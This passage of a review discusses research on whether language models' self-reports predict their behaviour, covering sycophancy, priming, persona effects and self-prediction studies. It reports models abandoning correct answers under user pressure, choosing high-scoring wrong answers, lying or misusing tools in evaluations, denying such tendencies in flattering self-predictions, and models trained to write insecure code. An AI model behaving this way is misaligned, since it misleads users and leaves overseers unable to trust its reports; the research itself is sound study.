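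The specific questions came in two versions, each about a different policy. For the card game, the policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains. For sycophancy, they were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. The 27 settings and two versions gave 54 pairs of scores for each model on each task. One score measured how strongly the model endorsed the policy, and the other measured how closely its behaviour followed it. The researchers correlated the two scores within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

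When models answered the questions and did the task in the same session, their stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking. For honesty, the best predictor was the model's attitude to the policy, at .67. The average over these three tasks was .40, not far below the .47 between intention and behaviour in people. The best Big Five trait for each task correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

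Breadth now looks like a better explanation. The use of single acts is an unlikely one, because each sycophancy score summarised 52 dilemmas and each risk score 20 rounds of cards. The comparison with people is loose, though, because the human figure measures whether people with stronger intentions act differently from other people, while the .40 measures whether one model's behaviour changes along with its answers when the settings and the policy change. Except in the card game, most of the correlation came from the difference between the two policies. Within a single version, stronger endorsement was barely associated with closer adherence.

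The Big Five scores may also have failed to predict behaviour because they were unstable between sessions. When the same model filled in the inventory in two sessions with identical settings, its two openness scores correlated at .01, and none of the five traits exceeded .10. Differences that vanish by the next session can't reflect a lasting trait. Kocielnik and colleagues cite the scales' mostly acceptable alphas as evidence that they were reliable, but alpha doesn't measure stability between sessions, as the questionnaire about current anxiety showed.

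Comparing models with one another is a fairer test of a broad trait. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average, as the researchers had predicted. But models that described themselves as more open gave more stereotyped answers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With only 11 models and eight such comparisons, neither result is strong evidence.

### A shared cause or an earlier answer

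Suppose a model says that it will stick to its own judgment, and then does so when a user disagrees. Kocielnik's team distinguish two explanations. One is that post-training has made the model independent, and this produces both the answer and the behaviour. The other is priming, in which the questionnaire itself causes the behaviour it seems to predict, because an independent reply is the natural continuation of a series of answers in favour of independence.

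Separating the sessions removes the priming, because the model's answers are no longer in its context when it acts. The task in the separate sessions also did not mention either policy. If the answers and the behaviour have a shared cause, the correlation between them should remain.

A correlation that disappears could still have more than one explanation, since the model might simply have answered the questions differently the second time. The researchers therefore checked each measure's stability. They correlated the answers from the shared session with the answers from the separate one, and did the same for behaviour:

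| Task | Answers and behaviour, same session | Answers and behaviour, separate sessions | Stability of answers | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar answers in both kinds of session, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Random variation alone could produce a stability near zero, but it can't explain why behaviour reversed without the questionnaire in three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stability was about −.9.

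The average rates of switching also suggest priming. Models almost never switched to the user's side after answering questions about independent judgment, but they switched 43% of the time after the version about deferring and 55% with no questionnaire. Most of the .47 therefore seems to come from the questionnaire's effect on the models.

Honesty is the best case for a shared cause, because both measures were fairly stable and most of the correlation survived. But three models account for much of the .53 correlation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and the largest Qwen model had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven others were at .15 or below. A model could also reasonably endorse both policies, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence steady. Kocielnik's team treat the honesty result as provisional for this reason.

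A model can behave consistently without its answers predicting its behaviour. The models were about as consistent in the card game, which measured risk-taking, as in the honesty task, but their answers predicted little of what they did in the game, even when they answered and played in the same session.

The models' stereotyping was almost perfectly stable, so it must come from training and not from the questionnaire. The negative correlation is harder to interpret. Kocielnik's team compare the models to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it, but a simpler explanation is possible. A model might endorse sorting words without bias, reject going by quick intuition, and give equally stereotyped answers whichever policy the questions were about. Its behaviour would then contradict the policy it endorsed and match the one it rejected, producing a negative correlation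 even though the behaviour never changed. This explanation better fits the researchers' comparison of matched pairs of runs, in which changes in stated intention correlated only weakly with changes in bias (.16).

With all four tasks taken together, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3's rose from .38 to .66. The correlation for the largest Qwen model, which had done best in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

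Even filling in the Big Five inventory changed how the models behaved afterwards. They turned over 13.2 cards on average, compared with 8.9 without the inventory, and switched sides in 17% of the dilemmas instead of 55%. Yet their scores on the inventory predicted neither behaviour. A developer who gives a model a personality questionnaire and then tests it for sycophancy in the same session could therefore greatly underestimate how sycophantic it will be with users.

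### What a persona changes

If a default persona varies too little from run to run to reveal a link with behaviour, researchers can assign personas to create larger differences. Han and colleagues told their models to play an agreeable character, with descriptions such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and phrased the instruction in three ways. They then checked whether self-reports or behaviour could be used to tell which runs had the persona.

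Self-reports showed very clearly whether a model was playing an assigned character. In one typical result, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was playing the agreeable character by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Only one of the three phrasings of the persona had a significant effect on sycophancy, and it was small. A disciplined, goal-oriented persona also raised self-reported self-regulation but didn't reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

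These results may reflect the choice of task as much as the personas. A compassionate person has no particular reason to change her mind about a moral dilemma because someone disagrees with her. The agreeable persona might have changed the models' tone or how they treated a user in distress, but neither task would have detected that.

Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 personas not built around personality traits, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas made self-reports more stable. The correlation between separate sessions rose from .01 to .61 for openness scores and from .53 to .67 for stated intentions. The models could evidently recreate a character from its description in each session.

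But the link between answers and behaviour in separate sessions hardly improved. The correlation for sycophancy rose from −.07 to .09, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38, mainly because it dropped in the three models where it had been very high. None of the nine models without a clearly positive correlation gained one. This isn't very surprising, since the fact that a character drives a bus doesn't indicate how that character would respond to pressure over a moral dilemma.

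A model's survey answers can predict its behaviour when its assigned persona includes the opinion in question. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025), models played people with a given age, education and attitude to a topic such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. Each persona answered a short survey alone and then discussed the topic with another. In the study's main model, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, agreement between two personas fell from 3.76 to 1.90 on a five-point scale as their survey answers moved from identical to opposite. The model had the persona's description during both the survey and the discussion, which is the obvious explanation for the link.

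The survey answers predicted behaviour only roughly. Pairs of personas who both strongly liked something averaged 4.8 for agreement, but pairs who both strongly disliked it averaged only 2.6, although their opinions were just as close. Two personas with opposite views agreed slightly more when the researchers told them to hold firm.

### Scenarios that track traits in people

When a trait score is unrelated to behaviour on a task, the result is hard to interpret unless the task is known to measure that trait. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore first tested their tasks on people. Each scenario targets one facet of the BFI-2. The respondent answers with a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate or how much extra to pay, and then explains the decision in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 converts the decision and explanation into a score from 1 to 5.

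The researchers kept a scenario only if people's scores on it correlated significantly with their self-reports on the matching facet, and they revised or replaced the others. After three rounds they had 11 scenarios, with correlations from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. Most of these correlations are based on 94 people, and two are based on 47.

Those correlations are probably somewhat too high. When researchers keep the scenarios that work in a small sample, some will have worked by luck, and Yang's team did not test the final set on new people. Giving a number in an online survey is also close to saying what one would do, so part of the agreement may be between two kinds of self-report. Still, these scenarios are more plausible measures of personality than a card game is.

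To compare a model's answers with its decisions, the researchers calculate a gap:

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

Here *K* is the self-reported score for trait *i* in run *m*, *D* is the score from the decisions, and *M* is the number of runs (three). A model whose two scores differ by one point on two of the Big Five and match on the other three has a gap of 2/5, or .40. Before calculating the gap, the researchers adjust the judge's scores so they are spread out like people's scores on the inventory.

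People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. On every trait, their average self-report was within 0.2 points of their average decision score, so nearly all of the gap comes from individuals whose two scores differ, some in one direction and some in the other.

Eleven of the 14 models had larger gaps than people. MiniMax-M2.5 had the largest, at 2.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 1.83. Flattering self-reports account for much of this. GLM-5's self-report scored 1.08 for neuroticism, almost the lowest possible score, while its decisions scored 3.39. That difference produces about 60% of its gap of 1.79.

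The smallest gap, 0.189, was for a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Its self-reports were between 3.00 and 3.17 on all five traits, and most of its decision scores were also near 3, the midpoint of the scale. Scores this close to the midpoint produce a small gap whatever their cause, so the gap doesn't show that the model's self-reports are more accurate than people's. A model scores 3 on a balanced inventory if it agrees with every item, and averages 3 if it answers at random. If its decisions are equally uninformative, they will seem consistent with its self-reports.

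The gap therefore favours moderate scores over extreme ones. A correlation across models avoids this problem because it measures whether models that rate themselves higher on a trait also show more of it in their behaviour. The correlations, calculated from the average scores that Yang and colleagues report for the 14 models, are .45 for conscientiousness, .08 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. With so few models, none is clearly different from zero. They provide no evidence that self-reports generally rank models correctly, though conscientiousness may be worth testing with more models.

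Yang's team also told the models to be high on a trait (target score 4) or low (target score 2). For 12 of the 14 models, self-reports came closer to the targets than decisions did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed the targets by an average of 0.31 points in its self-reports and 0.54 in its decisions.

But the personas did affect the decisions. A model whose decisions stayed at the same score between 2 and 4 under both instructions would miss the target scores by an average of 1 point. Across the 14 models, the average miss was 0.59 points for decisions and 0.44 for self-reports. This gap between self-reports and behaviour is much smaller than the one Han's team found with the agreeable persona. The most likely reason is that Yang's scenarios were designed to bring out the trait that the instruction named.

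The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model write, before each decision, what its traits are, which of them the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. This lowered the average gap from 1.13 to 0.89 in the 13 models with results for both conditions. In seven models, simply reminding the model of its persona narrowed the gap by about four fifths as much. Both methods put a self-description into the session just before the model acts, so they may work through the same priming that made Kocielnik's models look independent.

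## Rating language models from the outside

Most of the studies that compared language models' answers with their behaviour measured human traits, such as the Big Five. The two may have failed to match because those were the wrong traits for a language model. Contreras (2026) therefore wrote a questionnaire about things that language models do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares the models' answers with ratings by people, ratings by machine judges, and counts of words and phrases for the same 25 models from 17 developers.

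### A questionnaire about being an assistant

Contreras began with 12 tendencies known to differ between models, such as hedging, flattering the user and refusing harmless requests. For each tendency, Contreras used 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five multiple-choice scenarios, 300 items in total. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Every model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new session.

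A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, which kept 100 of the statements:

| Trait | A high scorer describes itself as | Statements | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting to the user and engaging with them | 29 | .97 |
| Deference | staying within the request and withholding judgment | 26 | .97 |
| Guardedness | cautious, and ready to refuse ambiguous requests | 16 | .94 |
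| Boldness | original, confident and opinionated | 10 | .93 |
| Verbosity | adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 19 | .94 |

The loadings from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15, with congruence of at least .957 for every factor. The choice of five factors was partly a judgment call, since a standard procedure had suggested 19, most of them tiny. The factors also depend somewhat on which models are included. Without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to .61.

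The final scales have a weakness that these figures don't show. Contreras wrote about half the statements in reverse, but among those retained in each scale, agreement always counts in the same direction. Agreeing with any responsiveness statement lowers the responsiveness score, and agreeing with any verbosity statement raises the verbosity score. A model therefore scores as more responsive both for denying that it treats instructions as a starting point and for denying that it follows them exactly. Meyer and colleagues found that such scales can have high alphas for language models just because the models differ in how readily they agree.

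The correlations between the scales partly fit a general habit of agreeing with the statements. Agreement lowers the responsiveness score and raises the boldness score, and the two scores correlate at −.63. But such a habit should link all ten pairs of scales, and seven pairs correlate at .28 or less in absolute value, so the statements' content must matter too.

Another reason for caution is that the two kinds of self-report didn't agree. When Contreras ranked the models by their answers to the scenarios, the ranking was unrelated to their ranking by the statements about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07).

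### Twenty requests and 2,500 replies

To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each trait. In one, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, so the model can either object or defer. In another, a user asks how a crocodile differs from an alligator, which a verbose model might answer at length. Each model replied to each request five times, giving 2,500 replies.

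A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. They rated one statement for each trait. For guardedness, it was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three machine judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the same statements for all 2,500 replies, except those from their own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models:

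| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People's ratings of the models correlated with the judges' ratings at .51 on average, so the models differed in ways that outsiders could see. The models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). For comparison, a single observer's ratings of a person correlate with that person's self-ratings at .29 to .41.

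The reliability of people's ratings is modest, so we should check how much of the gap it explains. For guardedness, the ratings had a reliability of .62 and the self-reports had a reliability of .975 between the two halves of the runs. Spearman's correction gives

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{-.14}{\sqrt{.975 \times .62}} = \frac{-.14}{.78} = -.18$$

If the models' true scores on the two measures had matched perfectly, the expected correlation would have been .78. Guardedness is also the trait on which people and judges agreed most. Its null result is therefore informative, because people could see stable differences between models that the self-reports didn't reflect. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

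It is less clear that those differences were in caution. "Held back from fully engaging" could also describe a short or half-hearted answer. People's ratings of guardedness and responsiveness correlate at about −.75, calculated from the scores Contreras reports for each model, so the raters seem to have treated the two as near opposites. In the self-reports, the two scales were almost unrelated. On the four requests meant to bring out caution, such as one for a scene about getting a fake driving licence, self-reported guardedness correlated with people's ratings of it at .35. That estimate rests on very few ratings and its interval includes zero, but models' self-reports could still reflect something about their caution.

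### What word counts add

Verbosity is the partial exception to the gap. Correcting for unreliability raises its correlation from .40 to .71, although the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −.18 to .70. When Contreras analysed each request separately, verbosity was also the only trait on which self-report and people's ratings agreed reliably, with an average correlation of .22.

Yet self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a model's replies. Many of the verbosity statements are about disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help, and a model can write a long answer without any of these. Self-reported verbosity correlated somewhat more strongly with the number of offers of further help (.35).

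Counts like these are the closest equivalent to Ana's recorder. They need no raters, and two researchers who count the same text will get the same result. But someone still has to decide what a count measures. To measure guardedness, Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and advice to consult a professional. Models that used more of them got lower guardedness ratings from people (−.42). A thorough answer about whether magic mushrooms help with depression might well recommend seeing a doctor, so the count may have included careful answers as well as refusals. The count correlated at .39 with self-reported guardedness, which might mean the models' answers reflected a cautious way of writing. Contreras doesn't interpret this correlation, because the count had failed its check against human ratings.

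Machine judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with the reply's word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Verbosity was defined as giving more information than the user asked for, but the machine judges' ratings came close to measuring length.

### When judges agree with the model and people don't

On responsiveness, self-report correlated at .53 with machine judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against machine judges would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

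A bias shared by language models could produce this pattern. Suppose post-training gives models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Models that have absorbed more of it might both describe themselves and write that way. Judges trained in similar ways would rate that style more highly, while people might care less about it. Using three judges wouldn't remove such a bias, just as averaging doesn't remove a stereotype that all human raters share. Not letting judges rate their own developer's models prevents them from favouring those models, but it doesn't remove a preference that all developers' models share.

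Length and formatting alone don't explain the correlation between the judges' ratings and the self-reports, which rose from .53 to .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

Ability is another possible explanation. More capable models may be less likely to agree with every statement, which would raise their responsiveness scores, and they may also write better replies. The judges' ratings would then reflect a real difference that people missed.

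With 25 models, the evidence for a shared bias is weak. Contreras tested whether one common factor could explain all three measures. If their loadings on it are *s* for self-report, *p* for people and *j* for judges, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the judges gives

$$r_{sj}\,r_{pj} = (sj)(pj) = j^2\,(sp) \le sp = r_{sp}$$

because *j*² can't be greater than 1. With one common factor, self-report and people should therefore correlate at .53 × .59 or more, which is about .31. The observed correlation of .18 is lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.36 to .07, so a single factor is still possible. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 was just significant (*p* = .04), but it wouldn't be after correcting for the five traits tested. Some of the 25 models also come from the same developer, which makes the effective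 sample smaller still.

### Personalities that users didn't notice

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, had raters talk to chatbots themselves, whereas Contreras's raters read other people's exchanges with models. They made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o by giving each an extremely high or low level of one Big Five trait and one of five jobs, such as planning a trip or interviewing a job applicant. Each of 500 people worked with one chatbot and then rated it on a short Big Five inventory.

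The chatbots filled in three inventories, whose scores for the same trait correlated at .85 or more on average. Their self-reports correlated with users' ratings at .58 for agreeableness but only .20 to .33 for the other traits. Here are the average scores, from 1 to 5, for chatbots that offered emotional support:

| Assigned trait | Self-report, high and low versions | Users' ratings, high and low versions |
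|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.99 and 1.70 | 4.50 and 1.87 |
| Extraversion | 4.91 and 1.27 | 3.93 and 3.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.47 and 1.10 | 3.93 and 3.97 |
| Neuroticism | 4.87 and 1.17 | 2.27 and 1.70 |
| Openness | 4.75 and 1.31 | 3.83 and 3.23 |

Each of the users' averages comes from only ten people, but the pattern is clear. The self-reports mostly repeated the instructions. Users noticed whether a chatbot was agreeable, but couldn't tell a highly conscientious one from a careless one in short conversations about someone's distress, which give a chatbot little opportunity to be organised. In travel planning, users rated the conscientious versions at 4.60 and the careless ones at 3.20.

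The agreement that Zou and colleagues call poor is no worse than the agreement between people's self-ratings and strangers' ratings of them, which ranges from .08 to .22 across the Big Five. Strangers are a fair comparison, because a user who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot barely knows it. But the chatbots had extreme personalities, which should have made them much easier to judge than ordinary people.

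Users' ratings of the chatbot's personality were also far better than its self-reports at predicting how much they liked using it. For conscientiousness in travel planning, the correlation was .76 for users' ratings and .04 for self-reports. But the same users rated both the chatbot's personality and their experience, so someone who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything more favourably.

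### Rating a self-description

Raters can also judge a model from what it writes about itself. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a study by Koerner and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which seven language models and 70 people described themselves in German. They filled in questionnaires and answered open questions on topics such as their interests, hopes and behaviour under stress. Each model did this ten times, giving 70 texts by models and 70 by people. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' personalities from the texts.

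The models had described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people had described themselves. The human raters gave the models higher scores than they gave the human authors on every trait, especially emotional stability. The models therefore seemed more emotionally stable than the people in both self-reports and observer ratings.

This agreement is weak evidence about how the models behave. If a model writes that it stays calm under stress, a rater who calls it emotionally stable may only be repeating its claim. The rater hasn't seen it handle an angry user or a task that keeps failing, so in the Realistic Accuracy Model's terms, the relevant behaviour was never available. Ana's colleagues would be in the same position if all they knew of her was her dating profile.

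The texts do contain some behaviour, because writing is something a model does. Raters could observe style directly, and the human raters used it to guess whether each author was a person or a machine. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the chatbots. This creates another problem for the personality ratings. Someone who recognises a machine's writing may rate it as emotionally stable simply because they think of machines as calm.

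### What good outside ratings need

Ratings of behaviour also depend on the situations that researchers choose. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave models the same personality instructions for small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision and a conversation with someone in distress. A machine judge's ratings differed clearly between the high and low versions of most traits in small talk and the joint decision, but less clearly in the other two settings. By word count, however, agreeable versions used about twice as many positive words as disagreeable ones in all four settings. Whether a model's personality seems to change with the situation may therefore depend on how researchers measure it as well as on the model.

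Researchers also need many replies from each model. Contreras's human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of .31 with about 37 ratings per model. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that a reliability of .80 would require about 330 ratings per model for verbosity and about 90 for guardedness. The extra ratings should cover new requests as well as repeated replies to the old ones, since a model can answer one request the same way every time and still behave differently on others. More models would help too. Contreras estimates that researchers would need about 50 models to reliably detect a true correlation of .40 between self-report and people's ratings.

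Machine judges make large numbers of ratings affordable, but researchers have to check those ratings against human ratings separately for each trait. In Contreras's data, the machine judges were a reasonable substitute for people for rating guardedness but a poor one for deference.

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had GPT-4o play 100 characters with assigned personalities, as well as the 15 observers who talked to each character as a friend, relative or colleague. For most traits, adding observers beyond the first five to seven did not bring their average rating closer to the assigned personality. That could be because the observers all missed the same things, or because the characters didn't fully express their assigned traits. In a small check against human raters, the observers' averages correlated with people's ratings at .85 for agreeableness but only .48 for openness.

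Training on human ratings may make a judge more useful. Zou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the conversations from their study and the users' ratings, and its scores then matched users' ratings better on average than the chatbots' self-reports did. Such a judge would also learn any errors the users made.

Human ratings can contain a halo effect. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot, and they also rated the agreeable one as more conscientious, emotionally stable and intelligent. Researchers could test for a halo effect by having an agreeable chatbot make careless mistakes and seeing whether people still rate it as conscientious.

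## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

A self-description can be accurate without showing any self-knowledge. If Ana says she sometimes gets nervous before speaking in public, she is probably right, but a stranger could have said the same of her, because most people do. Similarly, a language model's report that it sometimes gives in to users who push back may be accurate only because most AI assistants do.

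A self-report shows self-knowledge only if it predicts the particular agent better than a general description of such agents does, and better than an outsider with the same information could. Klein and colleagues made a similar check for the amnesic patient D.B. by comparing his self-ratings with other people's ratings of their own parents.

### Twelve models predict their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied this test to nine evaluations of behaviour. One measured accuracy on exam questions. The others covered sycophancy, demographic bias, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's booking rules, transferring its customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The study compared twelve model configurations from six developers. Six were small or medium-sized models,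 and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with reasoning off and with a little reasoning.

Each evaluation measures a model's rate in several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and after each answer, a user insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons.

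The researchers asked each model to predict how often it would misbehave in each condition. For each model and evaluation, they correlated the predicted rates with the measured rates across conditions, then averaged the correlations. A high correlation means that a model can tell in which conditions it will misbehave more. A model that predicts the same rate in every condition scores zero.

They varied how much information the model got, and whether the question was about the model itself or about "capable AI agents in general":

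| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's rates in other conditions | .19 | – | .28 (an outside model with the same record) |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | .35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself worked about as well as asking the general question. The difference between .24 and .28 is small enough to be due to chance.

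The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted a model's behaviour from its record better than the model itself did, but it may simply be better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models read their own records and one another's. The models' predictions correlated at .24 with their own behaviour when they read their own records, and at .25 with another model's behaviour when they read that model's record.

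The .35 makes self-knowledge look worse than it is because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of each model's quirks, just as it does for Ana's friends. Comparing one model with one other is fairer. When the models saw the exact items, a model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behaviour and at .25 with another model's behaviour, so the advantage was close to zero.

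### How much there was to know

A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the reliable variation as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r*<sub>others</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach despite noise in the measured rates. With values of .60 and .90, the share would be about 56%.

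For exam accuracy the share was only about 4%, because the models did badly in the same subjects. When six models predicted their own accuracy and that of the others, identified by name, all five others predicted Llama 3.3's stronger and weaker subjects better (.29 to .50) than Llama did (.07). This comparison shows little about Llama's self-knowledge, because anyone who knows which subjects are hard for AI models can predict Llama's results.

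The misuse evaluation is more informative, because about 62% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Even with the exact items, a model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at only .06, whereas predictions about AI agents in general reached .43. The general predictions evidently drew on some relevant information that the self-predictions did not. But the models received only the opening of each long task, which makes any prediction harder.

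### Llama and the insistent user

The sycophancy results for Llama-3.3-70B show how a self-report can fail. When asked in how many of 100 such situations it would abandon a correct answer, the model answered 0 for every subject. Suppose it actually does so 10% of the time in one subject, 30% in another and 50% in a third. Its predictions would be too low and wouldn't show which subject is worst. The correlation between its predictions and its behaviour is also undefined, because predictions that never vary have a standard deviation of zero.

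When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions varied and correlated with its behaviour at .20. The average behaviour of the other models correlated with Llama's at .37. There are at most 57 subjects, so the difference could be chance. Still, a developer could use the other models' average to predict Llama's behaviour without asking Llama anything.

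Across all nine evaluations, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour at .53, more than twice as well as that model's own best-informed answers did.

### Why first-person answers are more flattering

Asking models about themselves did clearly make their predictions more favourable. In the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a higher rate is better, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. This looks like social desirability bias, though the researchers chose the comparison only after seeing the results.

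One possible explanation is the wording of the question. A model can treat "Would you lie?" as a question about its policy and naturally answer "I would not", or 0%, whereas a question about how often AI agents lie calls for an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. Describing the behaviour more explicitly could also make denial more common. A Gemini model's average prediction for choosing high-scoring wrong answers fell from 75% to 0% when the question explained what that meant.

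Flattering answers were sometimes more accurate. For high-scoring wrong answers, the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, however, predictions from a description were 19 points too low when the models were asked about themselves and 7 points too low when they were asked about AI agents in general. A developer who can't measure a behaviour directly should therefore usually ask the general question.

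### Training a model on its own record

If a model describes its own tendencies inaccurately, a developer could try to train it to describe them better. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to state how often they would answer yes to various families of questions. They then tested the models on acquiescence, meaning how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" endorses it than when "no" does. All four became better at predicting their own current tendency. Llama's correlation rose from .46 to .93, for example, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from −.17 to .72.

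But the training also changed the behaviour, because the same network produces both the description and the behaviour. Suppose a model answers yes to 80% of some family of questions. Training it to report 80% might also lower its actual rate to 65%. Its self-description would then fit the model as it was before training, much as patient K.R. described herself as she was before her illness. A second round of training could teach it to report 65%, but might change the rate again.

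After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (.95) than with its new behaviour (.85). Blandfort and Pawar also describe Llama, whose behaviour changed most, as partly reporting its old behaviour, but its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (.93) than with its old behaviour (.74). Such training can therefore leave a model with an outdated self-description, but does not always do so. The benefits of the training also did not spread consistently to the nine evaluations.

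### Predicting the next answer

The best-known evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from an older paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict features of their answers to single prompts. One question might be, "If a user asked you to continue this list of animals, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The models had to reply at once, without writing out the answer first.

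The researchers trained each model and a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested how well both predicted that behaviour on new kinds of prompts. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Training on more examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

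Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to answer prompts more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

These models therefore predicted their own behaviour better than an informed outsider did, but only for short answers. They could not predict the length of their answers or the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would do so with 76.5% accuracy. The 2024 results on sycophancy, the behaviour closest to a personality trait, agree with Blandfort and Pawar's.

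Later evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations of their answers were better for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their behaviour. The models improved, even on prompts from a new source, but the researchers don't claim that the models did this by consulting their internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a negative result, in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models.

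### Tendencies that training puts in

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a trait. They trained models to behave in a particular way without describing it, then asked them about themselves. According to Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, the models could describe what they had learned to do.

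Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with other models. They trained models to prefer risky gambles (such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one), to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation so that the user would say a secret word. They then asked each model about its risk preferences, the security of its code or the secret word. The answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambles, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

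These answers pass the comparison with a general description, since AI assistants don't generally try to make users say "ring". The comparison with an outsider is harder to pass, because anyone who read a few hundred of the training examples would also conclude that the model likes risk. But those examples aren't in the model's context when it answers, so it must have stored something about the tendency.

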